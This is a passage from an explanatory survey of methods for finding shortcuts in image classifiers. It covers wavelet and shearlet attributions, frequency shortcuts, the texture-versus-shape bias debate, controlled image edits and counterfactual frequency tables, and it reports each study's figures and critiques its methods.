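This comparison probably favours wavelets, because a few coarse coefficients restore a blurry version of the whole picture, whereas the same number of pixels restores only scattered dots. The advantage disappeared on μ-fidelity, which removes random groups of features and checks whether groups with more total importance cause larger drops in the classifier's score. The wavelet versions scored 0.213 and 0.171, while pixel-based Integrated Gradients scored 0.228.

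Another check is also doubtful, because the insertion and deletion scores on images were identical to eight decimal places for three different wavelets. Different wavelets divide an image differently, so removing the top coefficients should produce slightly different images and scores. Kasmi and colleagues instead take the match as evidence that the explanations don't depend on the choice of wavelet.

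Evidence about the kind of detail a model uses is more relevant to shortcuts. Kasmi and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet with three ResNets trained on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to fool a classifier. Averaged over 1,000 explanations, the ordinary network relied more on fine scales than the other three did. This agrees with earlier studies that removed frequency bands from the pictures, but Kasmi and colleagues did not need to remove any.

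A scale profile is hard to interpret without a second model for comparison. When the researchers reset the network's layers to their initial values one after another, the integrated version changed less than the noise-averaged one. They explain that even an untrained network favours coarse scales, so some of a trained network's profile may come from its architecture.

Their clearest example of a hidden cue comes from aerial photographs of rooftop solar panels. A model detected a panel in a picture from its usual source but missed the same panel in a cleaner picture from another source. The pixel heatmaps did not explain the difference, but the wavelet maps indicated that the model had relied on noise at the finest scales in the first picture, which was absent from the second. This is a single example, and the researchers did not report adding the noise to the second picture to see whether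 the model would then detect the panel.

Aerial photographs suit the method because each scale corresponds to a size on the ground. In the Google imagery that *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (2024) uses as an example, detail of one to two pixels measures 0.1 to 0.2 metres. In one picture, a solar panel was important at three scales, while a swimming pool was important only at four to eight pixels. An engineer can compare these sizes with the parts of a real panel, which is much harder with an ordinary photograph taken from an unknown distance.

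### A transform layer in front of the network

Developers who already have a heatmap may not need to run the network again. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) places an extra layer in front of the finished network. The layer takes coefficients and converts them back to the original input, so the network's answers stay the same. The attribution method then passes its scores one step further back, from the inputs to the coefficients. If input $t$ has value $x_t$ and relevance $R_t$, the usual proportional rule gives coefficient $k$

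$$R_k=\sum_t\frac{(W^{-1})_{tk}\,z_k}{x_t}\,R_t$$

where $(W^{-1})_{tk}\,z_k$ is the part of $x_t$ that comes from coefficient $k$.

In the alternation model, the row 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 has a score of 0.1. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the pixels 0.15, −0.10, 0.15 and −0.10, which looks as though two pixels count for the answer and two against it. The extra layer turns these values into 0.05 each for $d_1$ and $d_2$ and zero for the other two coefficients.

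The result is the same as applying Integrated Gradients to the coefficients directly, because $R_t/x_t$ is the average gradient along the path, which makes the formula above the chain rule. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) proves this equivalence for the Fourier transform. One difference is that a completely black pixel has $x_t=0$ and $R_t=0$, so the extra layer can't recover its gradient from the heatmap.

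The inspection-layer paper and much of the recent work on attribution to frequencies deal with sound and sensor recordings, in which a single time point means little to a person. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes two successors. FreqRISE hides random parts of the spectrum and records the effect on the output, but it needs many samples and often produces noisy maps. FLEXtime avoids both problems by learning which frequency bands to keep, but it assumes that the signal's frequencies stay the same over time, so it doesn't show when the important bands occur. A method with the same weakness for pictures would show which frequencies matter but not where in the picture they are. That is acceptable for a colour cast or grain but not for a patch of fur.

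### Keeping only the patterns that the classifier needs

CartoonX, introduced by Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, looks for a small set of wavelet coefficients that is enough to preserve the prediction. It gives each coefficient a mask value $s_k$ between 0 (discard) and 1 (keep), starting with 1 everywhere. It fills discarded coefficients with random noise $v$ that has the same mean and spread as the other coefficients at that scale. If $P$ is the probability of the predicted class, the method adjusts the mask in 2,000 small steps to minimise

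$$\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\big(P(x)-P(W^{-1}(s\odot z+(1-s)\odot v))\big)^2\Big]+\lambda\sum_k s_k$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first term penalises a change in the prediction, and the second penalises every coefficient kept. A larger $\lambda$ therefore gives a result with fewer coefficients.

The output is a greyscale picture rebuilt from the kept coefficients. Sharp edges take more coefficients than smooth areas, so detail remains only where the classification depends on it. For a correctly classified basketball picture, the player and basket remained while the crowd became a blur. Kolek and colleagues also examined errors. A network had labelled a man holding a dog "diaper", and in the simplified picture the dog looked like a baby. In another picture, the network had labelled a man's striped sweater "screw", and the simplified sweater looked like a screw.

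Such pictures are suggestive, but the viewer still has to interpret them, and Kolek and colleagues show some that nobody could interpret. In a test on 100 ImageNet pictures, they kept the top-ranked wavelet coefficients and randomised the rest. This changed the network's output less than pixel-based methods did when they kept the same share of pixels. Randomly chosen wavelet coefficients did no better than randomly chosen pixels, so the advantage does not come from wavelets alone. Computing one explanation took 45 seconds, compared with about half a second for Integrated Gradients.

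ShearletX, from *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022), replaces wavelets with shearlets, elongated patterns at many angles whose shape suits the edges of objects. It also addresses a problem with pixel masks, whose borders can create edges that were not in the picture. A classifier might then respond to a shape that the explanation method has drawn. The paper measures the share of these artificial edges with a hallucination score. In a test with a ResNet-18, pixel masks had extremely high scores unless they were forced to be very smooth, while shearlet and wavelet masks produced few artificial edges. Shearlet and wavelet masks also preserved more of the class probability for the amount of picture information kept than the smooth pixel masks did, with shearlets ahead of wavelets. Pixel masks without a smoothness rule did best on one version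 of this measure, but the paper rules them out because of their artificial edges.

### Frequency shortcuts

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, asked which frequencies a network needs for a whole class. Using ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they removed one frequency at a time from all of a class's images and recorded how much the network's loss, a measure of its error, increased. They ranked the frequencies by this increase and kept the top 5%, which they call the class's dominant frequency map.

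Wang and colleagues then reduced the test pictures of all ten classes to those few frequencies. If the network still recognises the class, the frequencies are sufficient for it. If the network also assigns pictures of other classes to this class, the frequencies alone trigger the answer. When both happen often, they treat this as a frequency shortcut. In the stylised training pictures in the table, the textures have been replaced, which should encourage a network to use shape.

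| Network and class | Own pictures recognised, original | Own pictures recognised, filtered | Other classes' pictures assigned to it, original | Other classes' pictures assigned to it, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, golden retriever | 90% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-18, container ship | 94% | 54% | 1.3% | 18.9% |
| ResNet-18, zebra | 96% | 80% | 0.2% | 11.8% |
| ResNet-18 with stylised training pictures, Siamese cat | 96% | 98% | 1.1% | 54.7% |

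From 5% of the frequencies, the network recognised most zebras but could hardly recognise golden retrievers. Training on stylised pictures removed the zebra shortcut and created a strong one for Siamese cats, based on shape. Which shortcut a network learns seems to depend on what makes a class easy to separate. In an experiment with artificial pictures, networks learned a class sooner if it was confined to one frequency band, even when that band was the highest.

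It is debatable whether the zebra case is a shortcut in the sense used here, because stripes are part of what makes an animal a zebra. Wang and colleagues point to failures, such as the network confidently labelling a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra. They also built a test set of related classes in styles such as paintings, sketches and toys, with horses standing in for zebras. The ResNet-18 got 2.9% of the horses right, compared with an average of 36.7% over all ten classes. The clothes are better evidence of a shortcut than the horses, because "right" meant calling a horse a zebra, and a network that doesn't do so because the horse has no stripes is hardly making a mistake.

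The claim that shortcuts transfer between networks also needs qualifying. Wang and colleagues tested a vision transformer on pictures reduced to the frequencies they had found for the ResNet-18 trained on stylised pictures. The transformer recognised 92% of the container ships and wrongly assigned 25% of the other pictures to that class. The frequencies evidently contain information about ships, but they can't be a shortcut that passed from one network to the other, because the ResNet-18 itself had recognised only 6% of the ships from them. The Siamese cat frequencies worked for both networks.

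Removing one frequency at a time can also miss frequencies that substitute for each other. Suppose a network recognises a class from either of two stripe patterns. If either one is removed, the network uses the other, so the loss barely increases and both frequencies rank low. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, acknowledge that the earlier method ignores joint effects and estimate that it would take 8,500 hours on one graphics processor for the full ImageNet.

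Their replacement searches from coarse to fine. It divides the spectrum into large blocks, keeps a random 60% of them, and measures the loss on pictures that contain only those frequencies. After trying many random choices, it continues with the best ones for each class and divides them into smaller blocks. Six rounds leave $0.6^6\approx 5\%$ of the spectrum, and the search takes 220 hours.

With this method, Wang and colleagues found frequency shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers trained on the full ImageNet. Most of these shortcuts corresponded to textures. Networks that used them could do well on new test sets that preserved texture, but did worse on drawings, cartoons and other renditions. A developer who tested only on new photographs would therefore overestimate how well the network generalises.

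The 2025 study also uses a looser definition, which counts a class as subject to a shortcut if the network recognises enough of its pictures from the selected frequencies, whether or not the network also assigns pictures of other classes to it. Meeting this definition shows that a small part of the spectrum is enough to recognise the class, but a class could meet it just because it is easy to recognise. The selected frequencies are also not unique. In five runs on a smaller dataset, the search found different frequencies for the class "airplane", which produced similar stripes at different angles.

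### What a frequency band leaves open

Importance in a frequency band only hints at which feature the model uses, because different features can share a band. The finest scale contains sensor noise, compression traces and fur, but also the sharp outline of every object. In the row 0, 0, 1, 1, the fine Haar coefficients are zero because the edge falls exactly between the two halves. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, giving 0, 1, 1, 1, the fine coefficient $d_1$ changes from 0 to −0.71. A model that uses only the object's outline could therefore have importance at the fine scales. Coarse scales are ambiguous too. CartoonX uses five scales on pictures 256 pixels wide, which leaves about 8 by 8 coarse averages. A model that relies on overall brightness would spread its importance over all of them, much like a blurry heatmap, and a model that relies on large shapes would use the same coefficients.

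Colour needs a separate change of units, because a frequency band does not distinguish one colour from another. The chain rule works here as well. For each pixel, replace red, green and blue with

$$\frac{R+G+B}{\sqrt3},\qquad \frac{R-G}{\sqrt2},\qquad \frac{R+G-2B}{\sqrt6}$$

which measure brightness, red against green, and yellow against blue. The earlier redness model, red minus green, then has a gradient of 1.41 on the second number and zero on the others. The brightness model, half the sum of the channels, has 0.87 on the first and zero on the others. Combining this step with wavelets would show reliance on a reddish cast as importance on the coarse red–green coefficients.

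CartoonX uses one mask value for all three colour channels and displays the result in grey, so its picture could not show that a classifier relies on a colour cast. Kasmi and colleagues found some indirect evidence about colour when they used a similar mask to find the fewest wavelet coefficients that preserve a prediction. As they increased the penalty for keeping coefficients, the background disappeared first, then the colours, and finally the object's shape. They infer from such examples that colour mattered less to their network than texture and edges.

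It is also unclear whether these explanations help people find shortcuts. Kolek and colleagues and Kasmi and colleagues relied on automatic scores and selected pictures, and did not ask users to detect a planted cue. A newer method, *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026), was tested with users. It divides a picture into nested bright and dark shapes, labels each by size and geometry (for example "small circle"), and computes Shapley values for these shapes instead of pixels. In the user study, 43 people guessed the object in pictures masked according to an explanation. They were right 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP and 91.7% with Grad-CAM, although they chose MorphoSHAP as the easiest to interpret in 60.1% of side-by-side comparisons.

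Guessing the object is a different task from noticing that the classifier uses the wrong cue. The automatic tests included Waterbirds, a dataset whose backgrounds predict the type of bird, but the study did not ask participants about it. Prabhakaran and colleagues say their method may work less well when a model relies mainly on fine texture. The method also leaves out the one shape that covers the whole picture.

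## What do controlled changes to texture, colour and frequency show?

Attribution methods estimate what mattered in an unaltered picture. Researchers can also apply a controlled transformation, a fixed edit that changes one property of the picture and leaves the others as intact as possible. They then measure how much accuracy drops over many pictures or how far a single prediction moves. If a classifier fails on greyscale copies of pictures that it got right in colour, it probably needed the colour, whether that colour belonged to an object or tinted the whole scene. Researchers test the same classifier throughout, whereas in the earlier tests on image collections they trained a new network on the damaged pictures.

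### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) describe the best-known experiment of this kind in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They began with simple edits of 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as "cat", "clock" and "truck". People and four convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet recognised almost all of the photographs, and did equally well on greyscale copies. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes of the objects, and the gap was even wider on drawings that showed only the edges. The networks may have failed because they had never seen such pictures in training, so these results alone don't show that they need texture.

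The researchers therefore ran a cue-conflict test, in which each picture has the shape of one category and the texture of another. They made 1,280 such pictures by using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine the object photographs with 48 pictures of textures. A standard ResNet-50 classified an ordinary photograph of a cat as "tabby cat" with a probability of 71.1%. When the researchers repainted the cat with elephant skin, the network's top answer was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%.

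If $n_s$ is the number of pictures that a network or person classifies by shape, and $n_t$ the number classified by texture, the shape bias is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

Shape bias is calculated only from pictures classified by either their shape or their texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, so all four networks classified these pictures by texture more often than by shape.

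Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the training pictures were responsible, because ImageNet does not require a network to use shape. A network that could only examine squares 9 pixels wide still had the right label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that surface patterns no longer predicted the label. On the resulting collection, Stylized-ImageNet, the network limited to 9-pixel squares reached only 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more robust to almost all the distortions they tried, including noise and low contrast, but less robust to blur.

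### Objections to the cue-conflict test

The test became the standard way to measure texture bias. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to it:

- The repainted pictures contain more than the texture of the second category. Colours and pieces of outline come along with it, so a network that answers "chair" for a boat with chair texture may have recognised parts of chairs.
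- Style transfer also paints the texture over the background, while the shape occupies only the middle of the picture. A convolutional network adds up local evidence from all over the picture, so the texture category starts with an advantage.
- Participants answered by clicking on icons, which were silhouettes of the objects. This may have nudged them towards shape, especially when they were unsure.

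The first objection is partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as any region whose statistics are the same throughout, so they count a picture full of bottles as a "bottle texture". Burgert and colleagues would count the bottles' outlines as local shape.

The pictures are also hard to interpret, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in such pictures. Their answers scored 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

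Kim and colleagues also criticise the shape-bias score. A network that recognises the shape in 8% of the pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that recognises the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. A rise in shape bias may therefore mean only that the network has become worse at recognising texture.

The measured shape bias also depends on which answers are permitted. The test excludes most of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, keeping only those that belong to its own categories. With this restriction, ImageNet-trained CNNs correctly classified the shape in 20% of the pictures and the texture in 30%, on average. With all 1,000 labels, the figures were 4% and 21%. The shape bias calculated from these averages falls from 40% to 16%, although the networks and the pictures are the same.

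### Removing one property at a time

Burgert and colleagues propose weakening one property and measuring how much accuracy remains, without putting a conflicting cue in the picture. They chose two transformations for each of three properties. The last two columns of the table show how much texture and shape remain on average over 800 ImageNet pictures, where 1 means as much as in the original.

| Property | Transformation | What it does | Texture left | Shape left |
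|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Patch shuffle | Cuts the picture into a grid of squares and rearranges them | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Shape | Patch rotation | Turns each square but leaves it in its place | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Texture | Bilateral filter | Averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, which spares strong edges | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Texture | Gaussian blur | Averages each pixel with all its neighbours | 0.35 | 0.66 |
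| Colour | Greyscale | Removes colour | not reported | not reported |
| Colour | Channel shuffle | Swaps the red, green and blue values | not reported | not reported |

The texture value combines how much brightness varies within small windows with the share of energy at high spatial frequencies. The shape value measures how well the edges match those of the original image. Burgert and colleagues cap the texture measures at 1, so one cannot tell from patch shuffle's score of 1.00 whether the seams between the squares added high-frequency detail.

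Texture suppression by blur is really an edit to the frequencies. Gaussian blur with strength $\sigma$ multiplies a wave that repeats every $\lambda$ pixels by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$$

At the table's setting of $\sigma=2$, the blur keeps less than 1% of the contrast in a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels, 29% in one that repeats every 8 and 93% in one that repeats every 32. It therefore erases fine fur but leaves the stripes of a zebra that fills the picture, although both are textures. It also softens the outline of every object. A later section covers researchers who filtered X-rays to find which frequencies reveal a patient's race.

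To compare networks with people, Burgert and colleagues used 800 photographs from 16 categories. They cut the pictures into 9 squares to disrupt global shape, the overall arrangement, and into 36 squares to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with the bilateral filter and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, either in its original form or in one of the four altered versions. They then chose from an alphabetical grid of words, which avoids the problem with the icons. Relative accuracy is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals.

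| Viewer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a modern CNN | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.969 |
| EfficientNet, a CNN | 0.870 | 0.240 | 0.892 | 0.987 |
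| Vision transformer (ViT) | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 | 0.977 |
| CLIP, a vision transformer trained on captions | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training recognised 95.4% of the original pictures. Its relative accuracy of 0.795 after texture suppression therefore means that it still recognised about 75.8%. When the pictures were cut into 36 shuffled pieces, it recognised only about 26%. An appendix labels these relative accuracies as plain accuracy. That is very unlikely to be right, because the ResNet-50 with modern training would then have recognised 94.3% of the pictures in 9 shuffled pieces but only 93.1% of the intact ones.

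Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and depend mainly on local shape. The basic ResNet-50 classifies images fairly well when they are cut into 9 large pieces and shuffled, but badly when they are cut into 36 small ones. Much of what it uses therefore seems to be in features between about 37 and 75 pixels wide, such as a head or a wheel. Networks with modern training lost much less accuracy. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly be because those networks' training images already had squares cut out or pasted in from other images, which resembles shuffling.

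The 800 photographs were also easy to classify, since the researchers mostly chose those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average relative accuracy was lower, at 0.62 with texture suppressed and 0.24 with local shape disrupted. Local shape mattered more than texture for 88.0% of the classes. The exceptions included corn, guacamole, stone walls and zebras. The zebra result fits the previous section's finding that a network could recognise zebras from 5% of the frequencies.

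The effect of removing colour or texture depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on five medical collections and five collections of aerial and satellite photographs. Removing colour hurt the medical models more than the others, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Suppressing texture hurt the aerial models on every collection, probably because fields and housing estates look like textures from above.

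These results don't show whether a classifier's reliance on texture, colour or frequency is a shortcut. Greyscale conversion, for example, removes both the colour of a mole, which can help a doctor recognise melanoma, and the tint of a particular camera, which cannot. To separate their effects, a tester would have to alter only the tint.

### Preference and reliance

The two experiments measure different things, which is why they appear to contradict each other. Cue conflict measures preference, or which cue decides the answer when two cues disagree, while suppression measures reliance, or how much performance depends on a cue in pictures where the cues agree.

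A classifier can follow texture whenever it conflicts with shape and still lose no accuracy when texture is removed. Suppose a classifier gives a category 2 points if the texture matches and 1 point if the shape matches. A cat with elephant skin gets 2 points for "elephant" and 1 for "cat", so the classifier follows texture on every such image and its shape bias is zero. Removing the texture from an ordinary cat image leaves "cat" with 1 point and every other category with none, so the answer is still right.

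A developer who suspects a texture shortcut needs both suppression and cue-conflict tests. Suppression shows how well the classifier would do without the texture, while cue conflict shows what happens when the texture suggests the wrong class, as with a person in zebra-patterned clothes.

Burgert and colleagues also compare reliance on different properties, and this comparison has a weakness of its own. Shuffling 36 squares may simply do more damage than a mild filter, so a larger drop need not mean a stronger reliance. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to match the damage. They describe each picture with a long list of wavelet measurements, without using a neural network, and find the combinations of measurements that best separate the 16 categories in clean pictures. The separability $J$ is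 the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them. The damage from a transformation is then

$$\mathrm{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

If $J$ falls from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues varied the strength of a Gaussian blur and of a grid distortion, which warps the picture, and compared accuracy at equal damage. All five CNNs lost more accuracy under blur. They conclude that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape.

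Matching the damage probably did not produce this result. Four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy under blur at a single representative setting of each transformation, before any matching. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64.1% of its accuracy under blur and 72.3% under distortion. The choice of transformations seems to matter at least as much as the matching. Jiang and colleagues replaced patch shuffle with grid distortion because shuffling creates false edges and mixes objects with the background, but a distorted image of a cat also keeps the eyes and ears, which a shuffled one may not.

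Jiang and colleagues fitted their measure of damage, which has up to 512 components, to the same 800 clean pictures that they later altered. It probably fits those pictures so closely that even a harmless change counts as damage. They say their conclusions depend on the transformations, models, pictures and measurements they chose.

Kim and colleagues' benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, shows shape and texture in separate pictures. The shape pictures come from 10 categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and the texture pictures come from 10 that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The score for each picture is 1 divided by the right label's position in the network's ranking of all 1,000 labels, so a right label ranked second scores 1/2. Shape sensitivity is the average score over the shape pictures, and texture sensitivity is the average over the texture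 pictures. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two.

A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this benchmark, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. As expected, all four groups of training methods that encourage the use of shape raised the shape preference significantly on the benchmark, whereas the increase on the cue-conflict pictures was not significant for two of them. But the cues in the benchmark's pictures do not compete, so it measures how well a network can recognise each cue on its own. Kim and colleagues picked categories with especially distinctive cues, so a value near one half for these 20 categories is weak evidence about the other 980.

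*The Shape of Events* (2026) applies both older tests to one network, which learned to rely on edges through transfer from another kind of data. Compared with the baseline, the network followed shape more often in the cue-conflict test, and its accuracy fell more steeply as the shuffled squares became smaller. The paper cites Burgert and colleagues as its reason for claiming only a shift in preference towards shape, not a reduced reliance on texture.

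The dispute over texture remains open, but the studies agree about colour in everyday photographs. Converting images to greyscale caused the smallest loss in all ten networks that Jiang and colleagues tested, and nearly always did so in the networks that Burgert and colleagues tested.

### Testing a single prediction

An average over many pictures may not hold for a particular picture. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2026) change one property of one picture in small steps and record the classifier's output at each step. For properties such as fur colour, they use an image-editing model that follows written instructions. Raising the setting that controls how strongly the model follows the instruction gradually darkens a light-furred dog's fur.

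They summarise the output curve with the average size of its slope. For $n$ versions of the picture, with $x_i$ the state of the property in version $i$ and $F$ the classifier's output, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\nabla_x F(I_{x_i})\big|$$

Small steps matter because the classifier's output can rise and then fall. Penzel and Denzler give the example of a young person whose brown hair turns grey and then white. An age classifier might label the person "old" with grey hair but "young" again with white hair, because some young people bleach their hair. Suppose the probability of "old" is 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 over five steps. The difference between the first and last pictures is zero. The slopes, calculated from neighbouring values, are 0.3, 0.3, 0, −0.3 and −0.3, and the score is the mean of their absolute values, 0.24.

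Random jitter in the output also produces slopes, so Penzel and Denzler add a permutation test. They shuffle the outputs 10,000 times, compute the score each time, and check whether the score for the true order is unusual. If the property had no systematic effect, the true order would be no different from any other. A smooth trend usually has smaller slopes than its shuffled versions, which put very different outputs next to each other. They call an effect significant if a result this unusual would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

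To check the method, they planted a fur-colour shortcut in cat and dog photographs. One network learned from dark-furred cats and light-furred dogs, a second from light-furred cats and dark-furred dogs, and a third from an unbiased mixture. They then took one picture of a light-furred dog and darkened the fur and, separately, the background.

| Network | Fur colour score | Prediction changed | Background score | Prediction changed |
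|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.0099 | no | 0.00060 | no |
| Trained on dark cats | 0.0109 | yes | 0.00006 | no |
| Trained on dark dogs | 0.0110 | yes | 0.00013 | no |

The fur scores are far higher than the background scores, so the method identified the planted property. However, all six effects were significant, including those of the unbiased network, so significance alone does not reveal a shortcut. On this picture, the biased networks scored only about 10% higher than the unbiased one, but the changed predictions clearly separated them. The scores differed more when averaged over all the dark-furred cats in the test set, at 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased networks and 0.0015 for the unbiased one.

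Penzel and Denzler also compared how well their score and six attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, predicted whether the edit would change the network's answer. For the attribution methods, they measured how much the edit changed the heatmap. On the network trained on dark cats, their score was right for 84.3% of the pictures, and the best attribution method for 67.7%. This advantage is unsurprising because their score, unlike the heatmaps, comes from the same outputs whose change it has to predict.

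Another test used a known shortcut in skin photographs. Coloured patches appear in many pictures of harmless moles, so a network can learn that a patch means "harmless". The researchers trained networks with and without such pictures, then gradually faded patches into photographs of melanoma without using an editing model. For a ResNet-18, the score was 0.00531 after biased training and 0.00061 after unbiased training. As the patch became visible, the biased network's average prediction moved from melanoma to harmless, a dangerous error.

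Reliance on a property can also change during training. Penzel and Denzler trained a DenseNet, another convolutional design, to tell whether people in portraits are young. After every pass through the training data, they edited one young person's hair towards grey. The network classified the original portrait correctly every time, but its score for hair colour rose and fell sharply, even late in training. A test of an earlier version may therefore not apply to the one developers release.

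### Counting edits over many pictures

Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, start from edits to single pictures and count their effects over a whole collection. A program divides each picture into named segments, such as "grass", "water" or "zebra", edits one segment at a time, and records whether the predicted class changes. An edited picture that receives a different class is a counterfactual image. For a segment name $l$, the Counterfactual Frequency adds up these changes over all $n$ pictures and the $m_x$ segments of each picture:

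$$\mathrm{CoF}(l)=\sum_{x=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m_x}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{label}(S_x^j)=l\ \text{ and }\ g(i_x,S_x^j)\neq c_x\big]$$

Here $S_x^j$ is segment $j$ of picture $i_x$, $c_x$ is the picture's class before the edit, and $g$ is its class after the edit. The bracketed expression equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

Unlike a heatmap, different edits to the same region can show which of its properties matters to the classifier. If blurring the grass never changes the classifier's answer but turning it blue often does, the colour of the grass matters. Hinns and Martens' later Segment Attribution Tables could not show this, because they average heatmap values instead of editing parts of the image.

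In their simplest test, Hinns and Martens gave each of the ten handwritten digits its own background colour and trained a small network, which soon reached nearly 100% accuracy. They then changed each background to the colour of the next digit, and the predicted class changed for every picture. The table shows the colour shortcut clearly because the cue fills almost the whole picture and the edit is itself a change of colour. This test was easy for the program, though, because it found the background by looking for the most common pixel value, which was the cue itself.

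Real pictures need a segmentation model, and the table can only include segments that the model has labels for. A standard model has 133 labels, none of them "watermark", so Hinns and Martens recommend a model built for the task. They also recommend matching the edit to the segment. Blurring barely changes snow or still water but changes fur a lot. A blurred watermark may still be recognisable, so they prefer to fill in that segment with a generative model.

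A plain count also favours common segments. Suppose sky appears in 900 pictures and editing it changes the class in 90, while a watermark appears in 50 and editing it changes the class in 45. The formula ranks the sky first, 90 to 45. Dividing by the number of pictures that contain each segment would rank the watermark first, 90% to 10%.

### Side effects of an edit

Every test in this section assumes that its edit changes only the intended property. Burgert and colleagues checked this for patch shuffle by copying only the thin seams between the squares of a shuffled picture onto the intact original. With an 8 by 8 grid, the seams alone reduced the basic ResNet-50's score to 0.540, and full shuffling reduced it to 0.069. A large part of the damage from shuffling therefore comes from lines that have little to do with the object's shape. The size of this side effect also differs between networks.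 With the seams alone, the network with modern training scored 0.554 and ConvNeXtV2 scored 0.911.

Greyscale conversion can remove shape as well as colour. A common formula for the grey value is $0.299R+0.587G+0.114B$. A red berry with the values (200, 0, 0) and a green leaf with (0, 102, 0) both get a value of about 60, so the berry's outline disappears against the leaf. Jiang and colleagues found that greyscale conversion preserved more than 99% of the texture and shape in their pictures. But their measures, taken from Burgert and colleagues, are defined on greyscale pictures, so the result is almost guaranteed to be near 100% even when outlines are lost.

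A classifier may also fail on an edited picture because it is unlike anything in the training data, and the test then counts this failure as reliance on the missing property. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) covered the same parts of each object with stripes and varied only the stripes' colour, which was black, a colour from the object or a colour from the surrounding scene. People did slightly worse with scene-coloured stripes (85.5%) than with black ones (87.4%), but the older CNNs did worst with black stripes. A tester who used only black stripes would therefore have overestimated how much those CNNs depended on the hidden parts.

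Researchers can reduce this problem by using two different transformations for the same property, as Burgert and colleagues did, or by making the edits more realistic. In one test, Penzel and Denzler avoided artificial edits by photographing toy animals on a turntable and measuring how CLIP's answers changed with the viewing angle. CLIP matched the toy elephant to its name best from the side and worst from the front or back. This method works for viewpoint and might work for lighting, but it doesn't work for texture, because nobody can photograph the same cat with and without fur texture.

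An editing model makes more changes possible, but it can also alter things the tester did not ask it to. Penzel and Denzler report failed edits of fur colour and note that people can look at the edited pictures and reject the bad ones. People would notice an obvious mistake, such as a dog with a new face, but would probably miss a faint change in grain or sharpness across the whole picture.

All these tests also require someone to choose the property first. A tester who tries greyscale, blur and shuffled squares will not discover that a network relies on the compression level of the files. Penzel and Denzler list this as a limitation and suggest combining their score with methods that search for properties automatically.

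## How does a generative adversarial network show what a classifier uses?

Controlled transformations only test properties that somebody has thought of. Another approach is to start from the prediction and find a change to the image that would alter it. The changed image is called a counterfactual image. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in general, ideally with as little change to the input as possible.

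Write $x$ for the original picture, $f$ for the classifier's output and $y'$ for the prediction one wants instead. The counterfactual image is then

$$x^{\mathrm{cf}}=\arg\min_{x'}\;\ell\big(f(x'),y'\big)+\gamma\,d(x,x')$$

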